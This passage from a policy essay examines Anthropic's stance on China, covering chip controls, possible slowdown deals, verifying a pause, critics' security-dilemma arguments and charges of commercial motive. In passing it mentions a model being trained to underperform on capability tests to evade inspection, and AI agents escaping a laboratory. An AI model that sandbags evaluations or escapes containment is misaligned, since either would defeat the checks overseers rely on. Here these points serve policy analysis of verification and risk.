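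Parrack's argument also depends on the chip controls, and another objection he lists is that they could fail during a slowdown. If China bought or smuggled enough chips while American companies were holding back, the United States could lose both its lead in models and the means to regain it. A government that wanted to slow its own companies would be wise to close the gaps in its controls first.

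Like *America First*, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because the American models it could copy would be less capable.

As long as China has agreed to nothing, Anthropic's two requests support each other, because export controls preserve an advantage that American companies can partly give up to work on safety. It is less clear how the two requests fit together once Washington starts to negotiate.

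### A deal that China could accept

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a deal that restrains both countries. Chip controls are the most obvious way to throttle Chinese AI, so they could help persuade China to negotiate as well as protect the American lead.

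But a threat helps in a negotiation only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. If Washington intends to keep every control whatever China does, Beijing cannot get any of them lifted by slowing down. Amodei's phrase "holding the line on export controls" leaves open whether the controls could be loosened after a deal. His earlier writings suggest that they could not be loosened much, since he has argued against selling the Chinese Communist Party any chips at all. Anthropic also expects a large lead to give the United States leverage in talks on AI governance, but it does not say what Washington should offer in return for China's cooperation.

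An equal slowdown would look bad to China. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries agree to halve their rate of progress. The gap in ability would stay the same, but China would need 16 months instead of eight to match today's best American model. Chip controls would make China's position even worse.

If both countries agreed not to build models above a certain level, American companies would reach that ceiling first and stop, and Chinese companies would catch up some months later. China might accept that, but the United States would lose its lead in the most capable permitted models. Anthropic would have to decide whether it wants a lead for its own sake or as protection until a reliable agreement exists. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he wanted to negotiate from a position of strength, which fits wanting a lead as protection. However, the hope in *2028* for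 a "commanding" lead that keeps growing fits wanting one for its own sake.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder bargain, in which the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs so much new capacity that even a rough limit would delay it significantly. The terms could slightly favour the country that is behind. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, letting each add one unit would cut the American advantage from nine times to five, which is still a large lead. Under chip controls, however, China might not benefit, because it would have too few good chips to fill the data centres it was allowed to build. Washington would probably have to relax some controls to make the offer worthwhile for China, perhaps by allowing chips that remain under inspection.

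Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down when Amodei first raised it, and some Western critics called his plan "a gift to China" (Leavy, 2026). Singer thinks the Chinese position may reflect present geopolitics more than a permanent view, and that it could change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China would then have a reason to slow down without American concessions. This is probably the best hope for a strategy that keeps all the controls, but it means waiting for something alarming to happen in a Chinese laboratory.

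The two governments have made a modest start on safety. Around Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded both. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, officials could use the hotline to explain that the attack was an accident. The hotline does not limit what either country builds, so neither has to accept being behind in AI to use it.

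The hotline shows that Beijing will cooperate on some safety measures while American chip controls remain in force, which counts against the fear that the controls rule out all cooperation. It is weak evidence that Beijing would agree to a slowdown, which would require far greater sacrifices from both countries. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. The governments could do this before they agree on what each would give up.

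### What inspectors would have to detect

Neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down much if it has to trust that the other is doing the same. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic set requirements for a meaningful pause in its report on self-improving AI. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

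How hard the checking would be depends on the limit.

| Limit | What inspectors would have to find out | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Power for new data centres | How many sites there are and how much electricity they can use | Disguise a site, or use old ones harder |
| Size of a training run | What a group of chips is computing, and for how long | Split the run between sites |
| Compute used for AI research | Which chips run experiments and which serve customers | Record experiments as customer use |
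| Waiting period for new models | Which model helped to build its successor | Use the new model secretly |
| Capability threshold | What unreleased models can do | Hide a model, or train it to do badly on tests |

Inspectors could check the first limit largely from outside, since large data centres need buildings, cooling and power lines. But it is the limit least connected to Amodei's worry, because a country could keep improving its methods on the chips it already had. A limit on training runs is harder to check than it used to seem. Judging by Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models, an important run may use only a small part of a country's chips.

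Lifland prefers limits on research compute to Amodei's capability thresholds. One advantage of compute limits is that they are easier to verify. Inspectors can count chips and examine records of their use, whereas thresholds would require them to judge whether a model's safeguards had improved enough to match its abilities. Inspectors would still need to distinguish research from ordinary business, which is harder because an AI company's customers also run experiments.

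Amodei's waiting period would require the most access, because inspectors would have to read a company's logs and know which model wrote which code. Embedded evaluators could do that in an American company, and Leicht expects them to see internal models, logs and communications. Such access is much harder to imagine in both countries at once. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show inspectors who answer to Beijing the evidence about its research that it redacted from METR's findings, and DeepSeek would have similar doubts about inspectors from Washington. The two countries would need inspectors whom both trusted, or tools that could confirm a narrow fact, such as the number of chips used in a run, without revealing anything else.

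Export controls both help and hinder efforts to verify a pause. Clark pointed out in 2025 that officials who track chips for the controls could also help to verify a pause, and chips that report their location would make that easier. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide chips. A laboratory that declared smuggled Nvidia chips to inspectors would have to admit how it got them, and might lose them. The United States might have to promise an amnesty for smuggled chips before the two countries could count each other's.

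## Does the framing feed an international race?

Some critics think Anthropic makes restraint harder simply by the way it talks about China, long before anyone negotiates over chips or inspectors. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic describes China as a threat that the United States must outrun.
2. Officials in Washington and Beijing hear this and believe it, or find it useful.
3. Each government speeds up its own AI or refuses to restrain it.
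4. Laboratories in both countries then have less time and less reason to be careful.

The first step is largely true. Anthropic dislikes the word "race", but it wants a commanding lead for the US and warns that there is little time to secure one. The later steps are harder to prove.

### Chip controls and the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each state's defences alarm the other even if neither is an aggressor, because neither can be sure what the other intends. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive steps from offensive ones, and when getting ahead brings a large military advantage.

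AI makes it hard for countries to judge each other's intentions and strength. The same chips can help design medicines or plan a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two countries may disagree about which is stronger. Anthropic says AI could change the balance of power. The more Chinese leaders believe this, the more an American lead should frighten them.

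Washington restricts chips partly to keep them from the Chinese army and police. Beijing can see this as a rival deciding how fast China may develop, so it supports its own chipmakers and looks for ways to pressure the United States. American officials may then take this response as proof of hostile intent and tighten the controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the process a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait.

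The Chip Security Act, which Anthropic backs, would require advanced chips to verify their location. The requirement is aimed at smugglers, but Chinese officials might see it as a foreign government tracking equipment that Chinese companies had bought. In 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia to explain a capability that its chips allegedly had, which the company denied. UTS (2025) thought the signal mattered more than whether the allegation was true, and expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency.

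The Current Affairs essay on AI and nationalism criticizes Amodei's January 2026 essay for never discussing the security dilemma or mentioning the United Nations. It argues that he helps create the danger he wants to avoid by stressing hostility towards China. The omission matters because his main remedy for a dangerous race is a wider American lead, which is what a worried Chinese government would fear most.

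But the dilemma explains only part of the conflict, because it assumes that both sides would be satisfied with being safe. Anthropic wants China to stay well behind, and *2028* refers to "the tools for AI dominance". A Chinese official who concludes that the company wants to hold China back is right. Gentler language could clear up a misunderstanding, but the two sides would still disagree about whether China should stay behind.

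### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, published a detailed critique of *2028* about two weeks after it came out in May 2026. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, Ding compares Anthropic to a church and challenges seven of its assumptions.

Ding doubts that transformative AI will arrive by 2028. In January 2025 Amodei had expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Ding jokes that such AI is "always two years away from being two years away". Six months later METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, which makes the joke less convincing. A reader had already objected in May that Ding barely considered whether AI could speed up its own development.

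Ding's argument is stronger when he questions how quickly armies could use new AI. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding points out that Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have shrunk to weeks. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and its main effects were on communications, transport and logistics. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". A whole army would have far more to reorganise. If Ding is right, neither government needs to panic about being a few months behind.

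Anthropic also fears that China would put AI to use faster than America if the two countries' models were about equally good. Ding replies that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, and that his forthcoming study finds China's army and civilian industry share technology and staff less efficiently than America's. Cloud adoption is an imperfect guide to AI adoption, but Anthropic mostly cites Beijing's plans, which show what it intends more than what it has achieved.

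Anthropic contrasts two scenarios, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which authoritarian governments shape AI. Ding thinks this repeats, in reverse, the mistake of people who expected the internet to spread democracy. He also points out that American and Chinese AI are already mixed. Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios has two closely matched countries agreeing on limits, so a politician who thinks these are the only options could easily see any slowdown as a step towards defeat.

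Ding covers the other three assumptions in footnotes:

- **First access to dangerous models.** Anthropic says the Chinese government would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Ding sees some truth in this, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply, but he says their scope is unclear.
- **Dependence on distillation.** Ding doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain about copying, and warns that its broad language could lead to rules that hurt American developers.
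- **Safety in a close race.** Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a finding from the Armstrong model that extra competitors can sometimes reduce the risk, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. He also expects tighter chip controls to damage cooperation on safety. He allows that this might be a price worth paying, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge it.

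Most of this criticism challenges Anthropic's reasons for wanting a lead but does not show that its framing makes anyone race. Ding comes closest to showing this when he accuses Anthropic of strategically using a "state of emergency", because governments that think they have two years to act are likely to hurry.

### Whether China is racing at all

Talk of a race can be dangerous even if no race exists. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of such talk as well as those of an actual race, and warns of developers cutting corners on safety. If one government wrongly believes that another is racing, it may start racing too, and its rival may then do the same.

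Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, goes further in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the supposed US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. Almost everyone promoting this story is in the West, he writes, and the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes a similar case and finds strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks.

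Chinese policy gives this view considerable support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's later research, examines the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national plan for AI. The plan concentrates on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

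According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, while Chinese developers compete more on efficiency, adoption and physical products. But the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba both talk about AGI.

China's modest aims may partly result from chip controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scaling. If so, Anthropic could argue that the controls have made a race less likely, but it would also have to consider whether China would start racing if it later got enough chips.

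Anthropic's case also does not require China to be racing towards superintelligence. Chinese companies are only four to nine months behind the American frontier, so they could build dangerous models while aiming for useful and profitable ones. China has said since 2017 that it wants to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is stronger against the idea that China is secretly racing to superintelligence than against the idea that China is a serious competitor.

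How much American companies can slow down still depends partly on China's intentions. If China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, it may not rush to exploit an American delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear to be racing, but might feel compelled to if the idea of a race took hold. The paper also doubts that the US has consistently acted as if it were in a race, because Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

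### What Beijing heard in September

Beijing paid more attention to the chip controls in Amodei's September essay than to the slowdown. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that two days after he published it, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and said that all parties should work together.

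China's Commerce Ministry said the essay confirmed that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan notes that the ministry treated a personal blog post by Anthropic's chief executive as White House policy. This is direct evidence for the second step of the critics' argument, at least in Beijing.

Chinese officials did not need Amodei to make them suspicious, however. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that, the day after his essay appeared, a top Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. American models can also cause alarm. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes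 the remark in *2028* to show how far ahead America was, but the remark also suggests that building such a model may frighten China more than an essay does.

Chinese state media were harsher than the Foreign Ministry. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. It also interviewed three Chinese experts, all critical, for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress and widen the American lead. The other two, a robotics researcher and a Tsinghua University governance scholar, mostly stressed Anthropic's commercial interests. Three experts chosen by a state newspaper are poor evidence of what Chinese researchers in general think, but Xiang's point still deserves an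 answer.

Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, raises the same difficulty in more neutral terms. She told the reporters that the obvious question for Beijing is what safety cooperation would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. She thinks each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. Ng had complained in May that talk of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

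The best evidence that talk of a race weakens caution inside China comes from a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just after the Trump administration released an AI Action Plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and it concerned the White House's words, not Anthropic's. But the effect is plausible, because Chinese officials who want to go faster can use American statements against colleagues who want to be careful.

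Beijing's anger in September did not visibly stop cooperation, since Xi Jinping's visit and the first steps towards the AI hotline went ahead later that month.

### The "gift to China" argument

In Washington, fear of China worked against Amodei's plan. The day after he published his essay, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". That Monday, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press.

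Leavy developed this argument in the online magazine UnHerd, under a headline calling the slowdown plan a gift to China. He thinks a country can win at AI either by making open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Open-weight models fit badly with a system in which inspectors examine a model before release and its owner can withdraw it afterwards. Leavy says China already leads in these models. People downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, three billion times in six months.

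The point about open-weight models is the stronger of the two. If safety rules led American companies to publish fewer models, developers in poorer countries might rely even more on Chinese ones. That would be a drawback of the rules, although Amodei opposes a ban on open weights. The claim about superintelligence depends on how long the slowdown lasts, since the United States could keep its lead through a delay of two months but probably not through one of a year. Being first also counts as winning only if the winner can control what it has built, and Amodei asked for more time because of that problem.

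Opponents of AI regulation had used similar arguments for years:

- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts.
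- Advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws said "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this kind of talk also reduces international agreements to unenforceable statements of principle. Such talk can make even contact with Chinese scientists politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two of them on Capitol Hill in spring 2026 to call for cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

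These examples show that people use the China argument against caution, but not that it decided the outcome, since companies had other objections to the bills. The speakers also didn't need Anthropic to give them the idea. But Amodei helped them in 2025 when he told ChinaTalk that opponents of American safety bills were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead. His concession was valuable to them because he heads a company known for caution.

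Anthropic cannot control which parts of its message politicians adopt. Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead of China, restrict chip sales, and slow down by no more than its lead allows. In September Trump embraced staying ahead but rejected a slowdown, and he had already approved sales of the H200 chip. The China argument had become a reason for speed, without the chip restrictions and slowdown that Anthropic pairs with it.

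Some of Anthropic's critics agree that the contest with China is real but still reject the company's safety proposals. In a May 2026 opinion piece, The Daily Wire accused Anthropic of "manipulating genuine geopolitical risks" to justify regulation. Warnings about China therefore do not reliably persuade people who want America to win that they should support safety rules.

### What can be traced to Anthropic

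American fears of losing an AI race to China predate Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Transformer traces them to China's national AI plan of 2017. That year Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

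The Biden administration imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, two years before Amodei proposed the entente strategy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how policymakers' general worry about the misuse of advanced AI had narrowed to China. Tarun Chhabra, now Anthropic's head of national security, was one of the officials who helped establish the controls. So ideas and people have moved in both directions between Washington and Anthropic.

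Anthropic has since tried hard to shape policy. In December 2025 Chhabra told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that the company published *2028* during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Whatever its reasons, this was a poor moment to reassure Beijing.

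Anthropic's arguments for tighter controls have had mixed results. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule and allowed sales of the H20 and H200 despite Anthropic's objections. But a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act about seven weeks after Chhabra's testimony, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips addressed a gap that *2028* had described. Anthropic may have contributed to both measures, but others were also asking for tighter controls, and the order of events does not prove that its arguments were decisive.

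Anthropic's warnings are even harder to connect to investment. China set up its main chip fund years before the controls, and American technology companies have commercial reasons to build data centres. The connection is clearer for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Shortly after publishing a 2024 essay about beating China to superintelligence, he started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres.

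Anthropic probably has the most influence in the debate over chip controls. Nvidia and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have opposed tighter controls, so supporters would lose an important industry ally if Anthropic fell silent. The wider talk of a race would continue without Anthropic, because OpenAI, Meta and their investors also promote it. Still, Anthropic's reputation for caution may make its warnings more persuasive than theirs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) groups Amodei with Altman among the industry leaders who argue that democracies must develop AGI first. Officials may find it easier to dismiss the alternatives if even a safety-minded company says this. Nobody has measured that effect, and it is likely to be small compared with those of the chip controls and the models themselves.

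### Which replies answer the critics

Anthropic and its defenders can reply that the rivalry would exist without the company. The history supports them and refutes the claim that Anthropic started a race. But their reply doesn't address the more moderate charge that Anthropic makes an existing rivalry worse, because a company can be responsible for that even if its competitors are doing the same.

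They can also reply that chip controls slow China without speeding up America. That is an advantage over simply building AI faster, and the evidence partly supports the claim. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the Biden-era restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, but Chinese models have not overtaken American ones. But Anthropic has asked for more than controls. Amodei and Pottinger called for "proactive development efforts" alongside them, and *2028* calls for the government to speed up the adoption of AI.

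More importantly, this reply is only about the speed of Chinese AI, while the security dilemma is also about what Beijing is willing to do. Controls could slow every Chinese laboratory and still make the Chinese government less willing to accept limits, or more willing to threaten American interests elsewhere.

Anthropic's third reply is that it supports safety talks with Chinese experts. *2028* favors such talks "when possible" and describes risks from advanced AI as a shared concern. Amodei's September plan goes further by seeking coordination between governments. These statements answer critics who say Anthropic treats China only as an enemy. Talks between experts could produce better safety methods even while the governments compete.

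But *2028* also claims that engagement has the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. A large lead may strengthen America's bargaining position, but it also leaves the country with less to gain from mutual limits. Anthropic could make engagement easier by saying which verified Chinese commitments would lead it to support looser chip controls. Chinese officials who favour caution could then tell their colleagues that restraint would win Anthropic's support for loosening them.

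## Is it a safety argument or a commercial one?

Many in Chinese state media and many American technology investors say Anthropic warns about China because it wants to hold back its competitors. If the US government did everything Anthropic asks, Chinese laboratories would have fewer chips and less of Claude's output to train on, so they would probably have worse models to sell. Smaller American companies might also face safety rules that Anthropic already largely follows.

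### Who makes the charge

Nvidia has been arguing with Anthropic since at least spring 2025, when it ridiculed Anthropic's stories about smuggled chips. That June its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei later called this an outrageous lie. Both men spoke at a San Francisco conference in September 2026, where Huang urged AI companies to "run as fast as you can". He said new regulations were unnecessary because companies could wait to release a product until they knew it was safe, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China would both reduce Nvidia's sales.

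David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means companies bending public rules to serve themselves. Sacks was objecting to state safety laws, which he said were hurting start-ups, rather than to chip controls. By July 2026, Axios reported, he was also applying the argument to official scrutiny of open-weight models, which made it more relevant to China because Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has a stake in how easily start-ups can grow.

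Anthropic's defenders have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" after Sacks's attack, is a partner at an investment firm that owns part of it, according to Fortune (2025).

Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Amodei cares more about consolidating control over AI than about safety, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), which summarised a Global Times report. Palihapitiya was an early backer of Groq, a chip company that runs open-weight models for paying customers. In the same report, Liu Shaoshan said competition from Chinese open models might explain why Amodei wants to cut Chinese companies off from American technology. Liu is a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen and works in the industry that the controls are meant to slow.

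Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, makes the most detailed case that Anthropic's argument serves its commercial interests. Yao and Guo argue that the warnings about catastrophe in Amodei's June essay on AI policy advertised Anthropic's skill at managing risk shortly before it sold shares to the public. They also argue that mandatory testing would add little to Anthropic's expenses, since it already tests its models heavily, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They do not call Amodei insincere, and write that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. Fudan is a public university in China, which Anthropic wants to deny chips, so its researchers are not neutral either.

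Yao and Guo also read the essay's passages on China as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. This part of their case is weak. Amodei had publicly attacked the president's decision to sell H200 chips to China. The same essay also asks for new limits on domestic surveillance, which someone trying to please the White House would probably have left out, since surveillance was one of the two issues that had led the administration to cut Anthropic off.

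### What Anthropic gains from weaker Chinese rivals

Anything that delays cheap, capable Chinese models helps Anthropic keep its prices up. By June 2026 some businesses were complaining about how much they spent on Claude. One executive called the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to American models at a fraction of the cost.

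According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in the securities filing for its share sale that distillation could make its models less distinctive and let competitors launch products at lower cost. It also listed the loss of its safety controls and risks to national security. A law against large-scale distillation would therefore protect Anthropic's income as well as the public.

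Chip controls might also help Anthropic by holding down the price of advanced chips, since Chinese companies that cannot buy them cannot bid up their price. Anthropic has committed to spending more than $530 billion on computing over the next eight to ten years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). It acknowledges in its S-1 filing that export restrictions have already affected how chips are distributed worldwide, and that further changes could affect what it pays for computing.

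It is unclear how much these gains matter. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor when selling to businesses, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, Anthropic had little to gain at that point from weakening its Chinese competitors. But he said this six months before K3 came out, and a cheap rival can force a company to lower its prices without taking any of its customers.

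### What the ban on Chinese-owned customers cost

A company's conduct gives some evidence of its motives, which nobody can observe directly. A policy is harder to explain as a business strategy if it loses the company money, or if the company keeps it after its interests change. A company that wants a rule for the sake of safety should also be willing to follow it.

Anthropic's best evidence that it will give up revenue for its China policy is its September 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese firms had been getting around Anthropic's existing ban through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic stopped serving any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it does not sell Claude. Its main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the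 intelligence services, wherever they operate.

An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Five months later, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) put the sum at "several hundred million dollars". Neither figure comes with a time period or a breakdown.

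Suppose the ban cost $300 million a year. That would have been about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, a serious sacrifice for a company that was losing money. By the third quarter of 2026, when quarterly revenue reached $16.8 billion, Anthropic was taking in $300 million in less than two days. But sales to the banned customers would probably have grown too. At the same share of revenue, they would have been worth about $1.1 billion in that quarter alone.

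Lost revenue also overstates lost profit. In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.60 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, and turning some customers away left more capacity for the others. The company also had a competitive reason for the ban. It said Chinese-owned firms could use Claude to improve their own AI through distillation and then compete with American companies. The ban is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for its China policy, but not that it expected to lose money in the long run.

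The ban also did little by itself to keep AI from Chinese companies. An Anthropic executive conceded that some of the business would go to competitors, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic took a larger financial risk in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the government's response appeared to put the company on course to lose billions of dollars in potential revenue. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it shows little about why Anthropic wants chip controls, but the refusal makes it less plausible that the company's principles are only marketing.

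### Whether its positions follow its interests

In October 2024, Amodei proposed denying chips to America's adversaries. This was three months before DeepSeek's R1 made Western companies take Chinese models seriously as competition. He could have foreseen that competition, but it cannot have been pressing when he wrote.

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is a better test of whether the argument is commercial. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company, which gave Amodei a strong reason to stop criticising Nvidia's chip sales to China. Two months later he compared those sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

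The argument over open weights in July 2026 also counts in Anthropic's favour. Supporting a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models would have been the most direct way to protect its business. Amodei opposed such a ban, and acknowledged in his statement for Anthropic that it "would protect US AI companies from competition". The measures he preferred would still hurt the same Chinese companies but would leave American businesses free to use any cheap model that already exists.

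Anthropic has been more flexible about other principles. In July 2025 Wired reported that Amodei had told staff the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he accepted that this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier. The Gulf states are not China, and taking their money is different from selling them powerful AI. But Anthropic warns about authoritarian governments, and it changed its mind about dealing with some of them when it needed capital.

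Anthropic also described self-improving AI differently to different audiences. In September 2026, Amodei urged great caution about it. The next month, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's securities filing as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing.

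Anthropic has been more consistent in its support for chip controls on China than in its commitment to caution. That may reflect how strongly Amodei feels about the Chinese government. It may also be because chip controls rarely conflict with Anthropic's business, while slowing down constantly does.

### Rules for China and rules for itself

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for rules that would bind his own company. He proposes outside tests and a government veto that would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated research and loss of control. Anthropic would also have to protect its models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. He wants Chinese developers to face the same kind of tests, if the Chinese government agrees.

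Amodei wants the United States and China treated differently on chips, however well their laboratories do on the tests, because he fears the Chinese government itself. Anthropic's support for testing therefore cannot show that its motives on chips are pure. For Anthropic, the nearest equivalent to chip restrictions would be a cap on its own computing power, which Amodei did not include in the law he outlined in November.

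His critics reply that even the testing rules suit Anthropic. Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answers that the rules could apply only to companies that spend above a certain amount on training, or only to the most advanced models. SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic backed in 2025, set a precedent by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. He adds that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

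This answer works well for universities and small start-ups, and it weakens much of the Fudan analysis. It works less well for the few companies close to catching up, the rivals Anthropic has most reason to fear, because the rules would cover them. But if Scott Alexander's low estimate of testing costs is right, a company that can spend billions on training can afford the tests.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone because it could not reliably separate foreign users from the rest. It objected that the problem was a narrow jailbreak and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explains that the order threatened Anthropic's whole business,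 because investors value the company on the assumption that people around the world will use its best models. Even so, Amodei kept asking for mandatory testing in July and proposed a stricter law in November. He had always wanted more safeguards than Commerce provided, so his objection to the order was consistent with supporting the government's power to restrict models.

None of this fully answers Palihapitiya's charge, which is about control, because a company that wanted power more than profit might willingly give up a few hundred million dollars. In an open letter in November, dozens of AI researchers and founders accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*.

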